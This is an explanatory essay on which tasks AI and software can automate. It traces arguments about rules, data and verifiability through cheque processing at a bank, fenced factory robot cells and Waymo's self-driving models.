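# Which tasks AI and software can automate: the argument that a problem must be formalisable and rich in data

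## The argument and its three versions

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do by hand or in their heads. It has always affected some jobs more than others. Within a few decades, computers took over much of the calculating and record-keeping that bookkeepers and cashiers did, while cleaners, sales staff and managers kept most of their work. Economists and computer scientists have tried to explain this difference since about 1960.

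The version that a general reader is most likely to meet is roughly that machines do well where the problem is simple to specify and there is plenty of data. Reading the amount on a cheque is such a problem, because the question has one right answer and banks have handled enormous numbers of cheques. Deciding which young company will succeed, or what a firm should do next, is open-ended, because nobody can say exactly what a good answer looks like and each case differs from the last. The conclusion is that judgement of that sort will stay with people, and some investors apply this to their own profession.

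Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Machines can take over a task only if it is formalisable (somebody can state it exactly) and data-rich (many recorded examples of the task, or of its outcomes, exist).
2. Open-ended strategic questions are neither.
3. So machines cannot take them over.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about whether the premises are true. That depends largely on what "formalisable" means and on the word "only". As the technology changed, researchers put forward three versions of the first premise: software does tasks that people can write as rules, machine learning does tasks that have many examples and a clear goal, and AI does tasks whose results a machine can check.

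### Software does what people can write as rules

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked which parts of a job software could do, at a time when most business software still consisted of instructions that programmers had typed line by line. They argued that a modern computer works on the same principle as the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. The computer's program must specify unambiguously what the machine does in every contingency. They called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since a commuter's familiar drive through town is nonroutine in the economists' sense because nobody knows the rules well enough to put them in code.

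The paper crossed this distinction with another, between manual work and work with information, and made a prediction for each combination.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Information work** | Record-keeping, calculation, bank-teller service: computers replace much of the labour | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers make the workers more productive |
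| **Manual work** | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace much of the labour | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks: computers change little |

A small model of production underlies the table. Output is Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, where L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour, C is computing equipment and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computing equipment and routine labour are added together, so a unit of either contributes the same to output, and the wage for routine work must fall as computers get cheaper. Nonroutine labour multiplies the combined term, so cheaper computing makes each hour of nonroutine work more valuable.

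To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined the US government's Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which rates the demands of each job, with census and survey data on who held which jobs from 1960 to 1998. They measured the economy's use of each type of task on a scale that set the 1960 average at 50. By 1998, routine information work had fallen to 44.4, and nonroutine "interactive" work, such as managing and persuading, had risen to 62.2. Tasks shifted most in the industries that adopted computers fastest, and this link was weak in the 1960s, before computers had spread. These results are good evidence of how hand-written software changed work in those decades, but they don't show a permanent limit, and the economists didn't claim they did. They wrote that nonroutine mental tasks did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computers, and mentioned in a footnote that pattern-recognising software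 such as neural networks was under development but had so far played little role.

To explain why nobody knows the rules of some tasks that almost every adult can do, the economists drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A skilled driver cannot pass on the skill by explaining the theory of the motor car. Knowledge that people use but cannot put into words is called tacit knowledge, and the 2003 paper gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as examples of tasks that depend on it. Programmers cannot write down a procedure for such tasks because the people who do them cannot describe the procedure they follow. Autor later named this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox" in a 2014 paper on employment.

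The 2003 paper already included two qualifications in its footnotes. First, a factory can often automate a task that seems to need flexible vision and dexterity by controlling the surroundings, so that every part arrives in the same place at the same angle. Second, a machine does not have to do a job the way a person does. Cash machines replaced much of what bank tellers did without comparing signatures. Tacit knowledge therefore prevents a machine from copying a human procedure, but a different procedure might still work.

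People are also poor judges of which tasks are simple. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as first-year students. The robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) compared this with chess. His university, Carnegie Mellon, had built computers that ranked among the world's hundred best players, but robotics could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. He concluded that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, a reversal of expectations now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain do it so well that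 nobody notices the difficulty, whereas abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old and people are not very good at it. This explains why people underrate the problem, but it gives no reason to think that perception must stay hard for machines, and Moravec himself expected robots with human senses and dexterity by the middle of this century. In the argument about automation, "simple" therefore has to mean simple to specify, because a task that a toddler can manage may be very hard to specify.

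### Two meanings of "formalisable"

A program that has to decide whether a photograph shows a cat receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, which record the colour and brightness of each point. Everyone who has tried to write rules that lead from those numbers to the right answer has failed. A rule about pointed ears fails on a cat seen from behind, a rule about whiskers fails on a blurred picture, and either rule may wrongly accept a fox. The task is therefore not formalisable in the strict sense, which requires a written procedure complete enough for a program to follow.

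Success, however, is easy to define. The program succeeds if it answers "cat" for the photographs that people agree show a cat, and for no others. People can check its answers without knowing what makes a cat recognisable. So the task has a written goal, which makes it "formalisable" in the looser sense, and it has plenty of examples, since people have labelled huge numbers of photographs.

The two senses of "formalisable" give very different arguments. If it means having a written procedure, the first premise was already false by 2017. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) reported in *What can machine learning do?* that the error rate of the best systems on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had fallen from more than 30% in 2010 to less than 3%, against roughly 5% for people. If it means only having a written goal, the premise is consistent with this result, but it also admits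 many tasks that seem to require judgement. For example, predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan is hard, but a lender can define exactly what counts as a correct prediction.

### Machine learning does what has examples and a clear goal

Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Mitchell, a computer scientist, wanted to replace the routine and nonroutine distinction with something that fitted machine learning, in which engineers no longer write the procedure and instead let an algorithm derive one from data. The older distinction had described the previous wave of automation well, they wrote, but extending it to the next would mislead. Their paper lists eight properties that make a task suitable:

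1. The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, as when a lender goes from a loan application to a probability of default.
2. Large digital collections of such input-output pairs exist, or somebody can create them by recording work as it happens, paying people to label data, or running a simulation.
3. Feedback is clear, and people can define the goal and a measure of success.
4. The task needs no long chains of reasoning that draw on common sense or wide background knowledge.
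5. Nobody requires a detailed explanation of how the system reached its decision.
6. Users can live with some errors, and do not need a provably correct or best possible answer.
7. The pattern to be learned does not change quickly. Spam filters cope with ever-changing spam because new messages arrive faster than spammers change their methods.
8. The task demands no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

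The list mixes several kinds of obstacle. The criteria about explanations and tolerance for error concern whether people will accept a system that works. Dexterity was on the list because robots were clumsy, which Brynjolfsson and Mitchell attributed more to the state of mechanical hands than to machine learning. The central requirements are those for inputs and outputs, examples, and a goal. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell explicitly contrasted machine learning with earlier approaches, saying that it works well when people can describe the goal clearly, even if they cannot say how best to reach it. They also turned their criteria into a longer questionnaire, which later work used to score whole occupations.

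This version is the closest to the popular argument because it requires both a specification and data. A payroll program, by contrast, needs no examples because it applies rules that somebody has written. The data requirement is therefore irrelevant to hand-written software.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell wisely limited their claim to the kind of machine learning that was dominant in 2017. Their fourth criterion is now the most outdated. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that a new stage of training had led language models to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between strategies. The change came from a different way of learning, which requires a different kind of data.

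### Learning from records and learning from attempts

Imitation learning starts with records of people doing the task. Each record pairs a situation with what a person did in it. The system is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a situation into an output. A training program compares that output with what the person did and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this on other records, millions or billions of times. Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, are first trained this way. The records are text that people wrote, the situation is a passage, and the output to match is the text that came next.

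This requires many records of behaviour, and their quality matters. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell discussed a program that works as an apprentice, helping employees while it records their decisions as training examples. Because it learns from many people at once, it may end up better than any one of them. But the group's skill can limit what it learns, and it can miss anything the employees knew that the computer never recorded. Records of outcomes can remove the first limit. A system that learns to label skin lesions from doctors' opinions will also learn the doctors' mistakes, whereas one that learns from the results of later biopsies can become more accurate than the doctors. Both kinds of record are data, but a field may have many records of decisions and few of outcomes.

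Reinforcement learning can work without records of people. The system makes an attempt, something scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Moravec described a simple form of this in 1991, using an imaginary kitchen robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef. At each step, the robot's program contains weighted alternatives, such as using the right hand or the left. A collision lowers the weights of the latest choices, finishing a job efficiently raises them, and after enough collisions the robot changes hands. Moravec also suggested that a later robot could rehearse the recipe many times in simulation, so that the collisions would happen only in software.

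For a language model, the attempt might be a worked answer to a mathematics problem, which a program scores by comparing the final line with the known solution. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Such a system needs a supply of problems, a place to try them and a reliable scorer, but it produces its own examples.

Simulation loosens the link between recorded data and automation. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell treated Go and chess as exceptions to their rule about long reasoning, because a computer can simulate those games quickly and perfectly and so collect millions of correctly labelled positions without a human player. They added that most real-world domains lack such simulations. A task with no recorded history can become rich in data if somebody builds a good enough simulation of it, though such a simulation may not exist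 even for tasks with long records.

### AI does what a machine can check

The third version centres on practice. Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, put it forward in *Verifiability*, a short essay of November 2025. He wrote that the best question for forecasting how computers would affect a job in the 1980s was whether a person could specify the work, as with typing or bookkeeping, and that the best question for AI is whether a machine can verify the result. Hand-written programs automate what people can specify, while the newer kind, in his words, "easily automates what you can verify".

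Karpathy named three conditions for the environment in which a system practises. It has to be resettable, so that each new attempt can start from the same point; efficient, so that the system can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score each one. A programming exercise meets all three conditions because the computer can restore the starting files in moments, run thousands of attempts side by side, and apply the same tests to each. Karpathy used the conditions to explain why progress has been fast in mathematics and code but slower in creative work, strategic work, and work that combines context with common sense.

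A few months earlier the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), had made a bolder claim. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do; a sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to verify. Wei proposed as a "law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He broke verifiability into five properties:

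- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- a computer can check many solutions at the same time;
- the check tracks real quality closely, with little noise;
- the check can rank solutions as better or worse, beyond passing or failing them.

Solutions to some tasks are very slow to check. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

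The demand for low noise adds a requirement that Karpathy's conditions leave out, that a precise goal also be the right one. Karpathy listed the time people spend watching videos among the verifiable things at which AI may pass the best experts. A computer can measure that time exactly, but it may not be a good measure of what viewers or anyone else want from a video. A system trained on it will get better at increasing viewing time either way.

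As evidence, Wei pointed to AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems. Most are easy to verify, and AI has so far solved most of them. This support is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also observed, a benchmark that is hard to verify would have trouble becoming popular. With few such benchmarks for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the progress came from checkability. The training mechanism is better evidence, since reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and accurate scores that take few resources to produce allow more and better training. Karpathy's review of 2025 described training against automatic checks as a major new stage in building language models.

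People can also make a task easier to check. Wei noted that with an answer key, a computer can instantly mark a hard competition problem, and that with a good set of tests it can do the same for code that would be tedious to read. The forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify, since "hard to verify" covers several separate difficulties. One reader replied that tasks which are merely expensive to check will probably be automated much sooner than the rest. Spending more money makes it possible to check those tasks, but doesn't help when people disagree about what counts as success.

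Even if the third version is fully correct, the popular argument's conclusion does not follow from it. Wei predicts that easily checked tasks will be solved, which does not imply that other tasks won't be. According to Karpathy, tasks that no machine can check could still be automated through imitation, which he called a weaker means, or through the hoped-for transfer of skill from checkable tasks. On his account, strategic work would be automated later and less reliably. Someone who argues that it will never be automated has to show that neither method can work.

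Strategic judgement has counted as human work in all three versions of the argument, each time for a new reason. In 2003 managing was nonroutine because nobody could write down its rules. In 2017 Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought a machine could learn to sort a lawyer's documents but would have a much harder time devising a winning legal strategy, which they described as a poor fit for their criteria. By 2025 strategy was slower to automate because a machine had no quick way to score it. The conclusion may still be right, but the first reason no longer supports it, because machines recognise faces well even though nobody has written rules for that either.

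Which version applies to a given task depends on the answers to four questions:

1. **Procedure.** Can anyone set out the steps fully enough for a program to follow them?
2. **Goal.** Can anyone define success exactly, even without knowing how to achieve it?
3. **Examples.** Are there many records of people doing the task, or of how things turned out?
4. **Checking.** Can a machine score each attempt cheaply and soon after it is made?

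## Cheque processing and factory robots: automation by written rules

Decades before they had software that could read handwriting, banks automated part of cheque processing by changing the cheque. In the early 1950s Bank of America began printing bank and account numbers along the bottom of its cheques in magnetic ink. Machines called reader-sorters could read those characters and sort the cheques by bank. A person still had to read the amount, because customers wrote it by hand.

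In the 1990s software began to read the amounts too. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, followed this change at one of the twenty largest banks in the United States, which they call Cabot Bank. Over 15 months they carried out 25 interviews with workers and managers and watched each of two departments at work for about ten hours. The bank's managers supplied the staffing and pay figures. The economists had no independent source for these, but the wages matched what workers remembered.

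### Reading the amount

The deposit department, on the ground floor, handled 2.8 million cheques a day. Until the mid-1990s its central job was that of the proof machine operator. A shop would send in several hundred cheques with a deposit slip, and the operator would:

1. remove the staples and paper clips, and turn the cheques to face the same way;
2. type in the amount of each cheque;
3. add up the amounts and compare the total with the deposit slip;
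4. if the totals disagreed, look for the cause, such as a typing error, a mistake by the shop or a lost cheque;
5. send the cheques to the reader-sorter.

In 1994 the bank introduced a camera that photographs each cheque as it passes through the reader-sorter, along with software that looks for the amount in a set place on the image. If the software recognises the number, it stores it. Otherwise the image goes to a "high-speed keyer", who looks only at the figures. A keyer who is unsure passes the image to a slower colleague, who compares the figures with the amount in words. The computer then checks each deposit against its slip, and a worker called an image balancer investigates any discrepancy.

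By 1999 the software read about 57% of the cheques. It sometimes accepted a wrong reading and sometimes rejected a right one. Wrong readings cost more, because somebody had to trace and correct them later, so the bank adjusted the software to minimise the total cost of processing. The same software could have accepted more cheques if the bank had been willing to correct more mistakes.

The new arrangement split the operator's job into four parts:

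| Task | Who did it in 1998 | Workers per million cheques | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove staples, face cheques the same way | Cheque preparer | 16 | $9.51 |
| Enter clearly written amounts | Computer | none | none |
| Decipher and enter unclear amounts | Keyer | 15 | $10, plus a bonus for speed and accuracy |
| Find errors when totals disagree | Image balancer | 22 | $11.00 |

In 1988 the bank needed 67 proof machine operators per million cheques. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the economists' shorter account published by the Boston Fed, gives the later total as 53. The software read more than half of the cheques, but the labour needed per cheque fell by only about a fifth because reading clear amounts was just one part of the job. Nobody lost a job to the software, since the bank was buying other banks and its daily volume had nearly tripled.

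Autor and colleagues classed the reading of clear amounts as a task that follows rules, and the other three as tasks that nobody could write out as "if-then-do" instructions. The rule-following label fits sorting, adding and comparing well, but it fits reading less well, since their 2003 paper used handwriting on cheques as an example of tacit knowledge. They do not describe how the bank's software recognised digits, but a program can learn to do so from labelled pictures, and a bank's keyers produce one every time they type in an amount. The deposit slip also provides a quick check on the total. Cheque reading therefore has a written goal, plenty of examples and a quick check, whether or not its procedure can be written out. The system around the reading, which decides where each image goes next, does follow a fully written procedure.

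### The exceptions upstairs

About 3% of the cheques needed individual attention, and these went to a department on the floor above. Some came from closed accounts or were for more than the balance. Customers had asked the bank to stop payment on others. Some were large enough that a clerk had to verify the signature, and a few were fraudulent.

Many of these conditions are easy to define. A computer can tell that a cheque is for more than the balance, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it. In the early 1990s the bank gave each type of exception to a separate group of clerks, which worked badly when one cheque belonged to several types. A customer who was short of cash might write cheques to several creditors and then try to stop them all. Each cheque could create an overdraft case, a stop-payment case and, if it was large, a signature case. Three clerks then searched for the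 same cheque in a large box, and each saw only part of the problem. The bank might wrongly charge the customer two fees.

Managers asked the clerks what would help, and the clerks wanted to divide the work by customer account, so that one person would handle everything on an account. The bank gave them 80 hours of training and made the change before the cameras were in use. The number of workers needed for 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530. Imaging then removed the need to search for paper, and by the end of 1996 the number had fallen to 470. The economists estimated that reorganisation produced about two-thirds of the gain and technology one-third.

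The only task the computer fully took over in this department was moving cheques from clerk to clerk, which had occupied about 30 people. It did not take over the decisions. Autor and colleagues note that a conventional program cannot handle a problem its programmer did not foresee, and exceptions are hard to foresee because they interact, as in the case of the customer with the stopped cheques. Managers found that the hardest skill to teach new clerks was to "see the whole picture". They began to recruit college graduates, and average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour after inflation. Some other banks brought in imaging but kept the narrow jobs, so these changes were not inevitable.

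Most of the staff worked on exceptions. One worker downstairs processed roughly 19,000 cheques a day, and one upstairs handled about 140 exceptions. The upstairs department needed about three times as many people for 3% of the cheques as the downstairs department needed for all of them. Exceptions had been similarly expensive before imaging, so the software did not create the problem. But because most of the staff were upstairs, further savings downstairs could make only a small difference to the total.

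However, the work that automation leaves to people is not always skilled. It is whatever the rules did not cover, which may be hard for everyone or only for machines. Removing staples was the worst-paid job in either department, and people kept doing it because no machine could do it cheaply. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes a more general finding by Autor and the researcher Neil Thompson. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both used to do a lot of routine arithmetic, which computers took over. The accounting clerks were left with analysis and problem-solving, and their wages rose, while the inventory clerks were left with work closer to stacking shelves, and their wages fell.

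### What newer AI changes at the bank

The economists described the limits of the bank's software in the 1990s. Current AI models accept images as well as text and can read much untidy handwriting. They can also use the amount in words to settle an unclear figure, as the slower keyer did. Poor handwriting is therefore no longer a reason to think that a cheque needs a person. To decide whether it could do without keyers altogether, a bank would need to know how a model performs on the cheques that older software rejected, not just on ordinary documents, and above all how often it gives a wrong amount with confidence.

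A language model with access to a customer's records can now consider an exception that combines a stop-payment order, an overdraft and a doubtful signature, without anyone first writing a rule for that combination. This removes the obstacle that Autor and colleagues identified, but exceptions often still lack an exact goal and a quick way to check decisions. Whether to pay a good customer's overdraft or waive a fee is partly a matter of policy, and if the policy is vague, past decisions may be inconsistent. Some mistakes also take time to appear, as when a customer notices a forged cheque weeks later. A model's general abilities don't show how many exceptions it would settle correctly at a real bank.

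### A robot in a fenced cell

Factories have gone much further than banks in arranging the work to suit the machine. Suppose that a factory wants a robot arm to weld a bracket to a steel panel. A person doing this by hand looks at how the two pieces lie, shifts them a little, and adjusts the torch along the way, mostly without being able to say how. The factory can avoid having to describe any of that:

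1. It makes the brackets and panels to tight tolerances, so that each is almost identical to the last.
2. A worker or a feeding machine places them in a jig, which is a holder with pins and clamps that accepts the parts in only one position.
3. An engineer moves the arm to each point of the weld and stores those points in order, together with the speed and the settings of the torch.
4. A sensor detects whether the parts are in place, and the program starts only if they are.
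5. The arm runs through the stored points, and the cell then moves the finished piece out and brings in the next.
6. A fence keeps people away, and opening its gate stops the arm, so the program needs no instructions for avoiding a person who walks past.

Each step removes something the program would otherwise have to handle. By the end, a list of positions and settings is a complete written procedure for a task that had none when a person did it freehand. The robot needs no recorded examples and may not need vision. Printing standard magnetic-ink characters in a standard place did the same for cheques. Whether a task is formalisable in the strict sense therefore depends partly on where it is done, and someone who controls that place can change whether the task is formalisable.

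Much automation uses this method. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the world's factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number in 2018. They installed over 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029.

The most common job for factory robots is handling, which means picking up parts and moving them, such as into and out of another machine. Of the 541,000 robots installed in 2023, about 280,000 were for handling, 92,000 for welding and 47,000 for assembly, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2024*. Only a tenth of that year's robots were "collaborative" models, designed to work close to people. Electronics and car factories buy the most robots. Both make large numbers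 of the same product, so they can spread the cost of a robot cell over many parts.

That cost is the main weakness of the approach. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, the federation's yearly statistical report, writes that the engineering needed around the robot, such as vision systems and process design, often prevents companies, especially smaller ones, from adopting robots. Specialist firms called system integrators can do this work, but there are often too few of them. Müller adds that the share of companies using robots is still rather small. A workshop that makes twenty of one thing and then twenty of another would have to pay for new jigs and programs each time, even if all its tasks could be reduced to rules.

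A fenced cell does not remove every exception either. A bent bracket may jam in the jig, or a part may slip from the gripper, and then the robot usually stops until a person comes. Such failures matter more in a factory than in a demonstration because the work repeats. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), the company Holiday Robotics calculates that a robot that succeeds at 95% of its jobs will complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time, if each job is independent of the others. At 99%, it will do so 82% of the time. Real jobs are often not independent, since a dropped part can block the next one, and a robot that tries again may repeat its mistake. People therefore remain in highly automated factories. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that most jobs combine the physical task with other work, such as setup, maintenance,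 quality control and exception handling. It also describes robots moving into places less predictable than a fenced cell, where the factory's method of removing variation is harder to apply.

Newer AI can help with the engineering as well as with the robot's movements. Holiday Robotics used AI agents to build simulated workplaces and to propose definitions of when a job has started, finished or failed. Software checked the proposals, but people still had to confirm them. In its experiments, the company found it difficult to ensure that the AI's definitions captured what the task required, even for repetitive factory work.

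## Driving: how the task was made learnable

A 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane classed driving as nonroutine. The next year, in their book *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of what computers could not do. The turn involves so many factors, they wrote, that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the driver's behaviour. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a study of which jobs computers might take over, quotes the sentence, and the blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* reproduces more of the passage. The driver faces oncoming cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, billboards, trees and a traffic policeman, and must judge where each one is and whether it is a hazard. Levy and Murnane contrasted this with approving a mortgage, which a lender can largely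 reduce to a rule about credit scores.

People can partly break a left turn into steps. The Federal Highway Administration's *Task Analysis of Intersection Driving Scenarios* (2006) does this for a left turn on a yellow light, beginning with the driver identifying the intersection as the place to turn. But only someone who can already see and judge distances can follow these steps. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* describes an even harder version, in which a driver turns left out of a driveway with no light or stop sign to hold back the traffic. The driver has to get through a gap in the cars coming from one side without being hit by those coming from the other. A person can follow the instruction "find a gap" without further explanation, but for a programmer in 2004, working out how a computer could do it was most of the problem.

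### From the desert to the city

That same year, the US military's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started. None finished, and the best covered 7.5 miles (DARPA, 2014). Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course in Nevada, and Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. In 2007 the agency moved the contest to a staged city in California, where vehicles had to obey the state's driving rules while merging, passing, parking and crossing intersections in moving traffic. Six of 11 teams finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss crossed the line first, in just over four hours, according to DARPA's timeline of the event.

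This was fast progress, though on courses that the organisers had designed. Google took the problem to public roads with a self-driving project that it started in 2009. In October 2010 it announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quotes an account of two tests that Google's founders set the team. The first was to drive 100,000 miles on public roads, which took less than a year. The second was to drive ten 100-mile routes around the San Francisco Bay Area, and a run did not count if the human driver touched the brakes. This took the team a year and a half.

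However, the project could repeat each route until a run succeeded, which a public service cannot do. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the project, estimated in 2013 that the car could drive itself only about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake. Rain was a particular problem because the car's lasers bounced off shiny surfaces.

### The parts of a driverless system

A driverless car goes through the same cycle many times a second. During a left turn at a traffic light, the cycle runs roughly like this:

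1. Sensing. Cameras pick up the colour of the light and the wording of signs. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures the shape and distance of objects. Radar measures how fast they are moving, even through heavy rain or fog.
2. Locating. Software matches the sensor readings with a stored map of lanes, kerbs and signals to work out exactly where the car is.
3. Predicting. For each nearby road user, the software estimates several possible paths over the next few seconds and how likely each one is. An oncoming car may continue, slow down or turn.
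4. Planning. The software generates possible paths for the car itself and picks one, such as waiting for the second oncoming car to pass and then turning.
5. Checking and acting. The software tests the path against fixed limits and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. New sensor readings then start the next cycle.

Engineers once built these stages from many separate programs and wrote much of the decision-making by hand. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, describes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) how it used one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to detect green lights. This design became impossible to maintain as the system grew. Separate modules also lose information. If the pedestrian detector passes on only a position and a speed, the planner cannot take into account that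 the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

Machine learning worked first in perception, where people could label pictures, and later spread to prediction and planning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. Its two main inputs come from a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model, a relative of the large language model that also takes in images. Waymo trained the slower model using Google's Gemini. It is meant for scenes that are rare in driving records but that general knowledge can help with. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, it is sensible to turn around even if the lane beside it is clear.

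A separate layer of software then uses written rules to check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would discover the rules for a left turn. The engineers made progress by training on examples instead, and kept written rules for the parts of the job that people could state, mainly these checks.

### What counts as good driving

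Much of the goal of driving can be written down. The car should avoid collisions, obey the law, reach its destination and give its passengers a smooth ride. A computer can measure each of these. Waymo's automatic evaluator, the Critic, scores safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness in turns and comfort in braking. The measures have to be used together, because a car that never moved would avoid collisions but wouldn't reach its destination.

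The trade-offs between them are much harder to write down. No law states how many seconds of waiting are worth one firm press of the brakes, or how small a gap in traffic a considerate driver should accept. At American junctions where all four roads have stop signs, drivers are supposed to take turns. Burkhard Bilger's *New Yorker* essay on driverless cars (2013) notes that most drivers nose forward into the intersection rather than simply waiting for their turn. A car that waited for everyone else to stop moving could be stuck for a long time.

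Driving customs also differ from place to place. In the "Pittsburgh left", a driver turns left as soon as the light goes green, ahead of oncoming cars that have the right of way, and the oncoming drivers often signal their agreement (doc.surf, *Pittsburgh left*). A driverless car in Pittsburgh has to allow for other drivers doing this, whether or not it should do the same.

Good driving sometimes requires breaking a rule. If a delivery van blocks the only lane, a sensible driver checks that the road is clear and crosses the solid line to get around it. Programmers can add exceptions for delivery vans, fallen branches, rubbish trucks and a police officer waving traffic through a red light, but they will not think of everything. For this part of driving, developers usually record what competent drivers do and train the system to act similarly, instead of writing down a goal.

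### Where the examples come from

Driving is unusually well suited to imitation learning, because a car can record the driving as it happens. Nobody has to label the data for prediction, because when a program predicts the rest of a clip from the first five seconds, the clip already contains the correct answer.

Ordinary driving supplies the most data. A carmaker can collect recordings from its customers' cars, and any car with sensors also records the other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around it. Hired test drivers produce less data, but their employer chooses the sensors, the routes and the style of driving. Waymo relied heavily on such driving for years, and reported in 2025 that its driverless miles far exceeded its manually driven ones.

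Data from driverless miles shows how other people react when a computer is driving, which data from human drivers can't show. It also includes the system's own mistakes, which training only to imitate the data would reinforce. Waymo therefore uses the Critic to find poor driving in the data, generates examples of what the car should have done, and trains on those instead. It tests the new software in simulation before releasing it.

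Simulation also lets the system practise. The simplest kind replays a recording, so the other cars move as they did on the day, whatever the simulated car does. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars react, so if the simulated car brakes, the one behind it brakes too. The system can then practise merges and left turns by reinforcement learning without endangering anyone. A computer can detect a simulated crash in moments, so this part of driving meets Karpathy's conditions for practice quite well, provided the simulated road users behave like real ones.

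### More data and more computing

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) measured how much additional data and computing help. They used 447,000 hours of recordings by the company's test drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, and excluded all miles driven by the software. From these recordings they made 541 million training examples, each with five seconds of history and the eleven seconds that followed.

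Their models took in the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, size and speed of nearby road users, but no pictures. The models then predicted the movements of eight of these road users, usually including the test car, one small step at a time. This closely resembles the way a language model predicts the next word. In the Waymo slides *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke compares such paths to sentences in a new language.

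The group trained 84 models of different sizes, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, at seven levels of computing. The prediction error fell steadily along the curve

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

where C is the amount of computing, b is a negative number, and L∞ is a floor that more computing does not lower. The floor may reflect how unpredictable people really are. It may also come from limits of this study, such as the size of the dataset or the simplified description of each scene, and the researchers could not tell which.

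Baniodeh and colleagues also worked out how best to divide extra computing between a larger model and more training data. With ten times the computing, the best model would be about 4.3 times as large and train on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computing, the best driving model was roughly one-fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed far more data for its size. They suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, much of it straight ahead, so it takes an enormous amount of data to include enough of the less common manoeuvres for a model to learn them.

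Several earlier studies had found little connection between how well a model predicts and how well it drives. One reason is that a small steering error can put the car in a position that no human driver in the records was ever in. So the researchers adapted each model to follow a route and let it drive in simulated traffic for 30 seconds at a time. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver had in the same scene. Failures consistently fell as the computing used for training increased, though the researchers caution that their experiments cover too narrow a range to establish a law.

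The method for choosing the simulated car's path shows how engineers handle a goal that nobody has written down. Every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible continuations. The software scored each one by its average closeness to the others, added a bonus for making more progress, and picked the best. The size of the bonus, α, determines how assertive the car is. There was no rule for setting α, so the researchers compared each model with human drivers in the same scenes. They adjusted α until all the models had a similar balance between runs that went much further than the human and runs that fell well short.

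The test counts a large departure from the human driver's progress as a failure, even if it is harmless. The study is therefore good evidence that data and computing make a system drive more like a Waymo test driver, but it was not designed to find out whether the system becomes safer than one.

A smaller experiment tested whether a model can learn to drive by watching others. The researchers trained models only on the paths of road users around their test cars, excluding the paths of the test cars themselves. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrated driving. This is still helpful because a test car in traffic records many other vehicles at once. However, all the observations came from Waymo's own sensors, so footage from other sources may be less useful.

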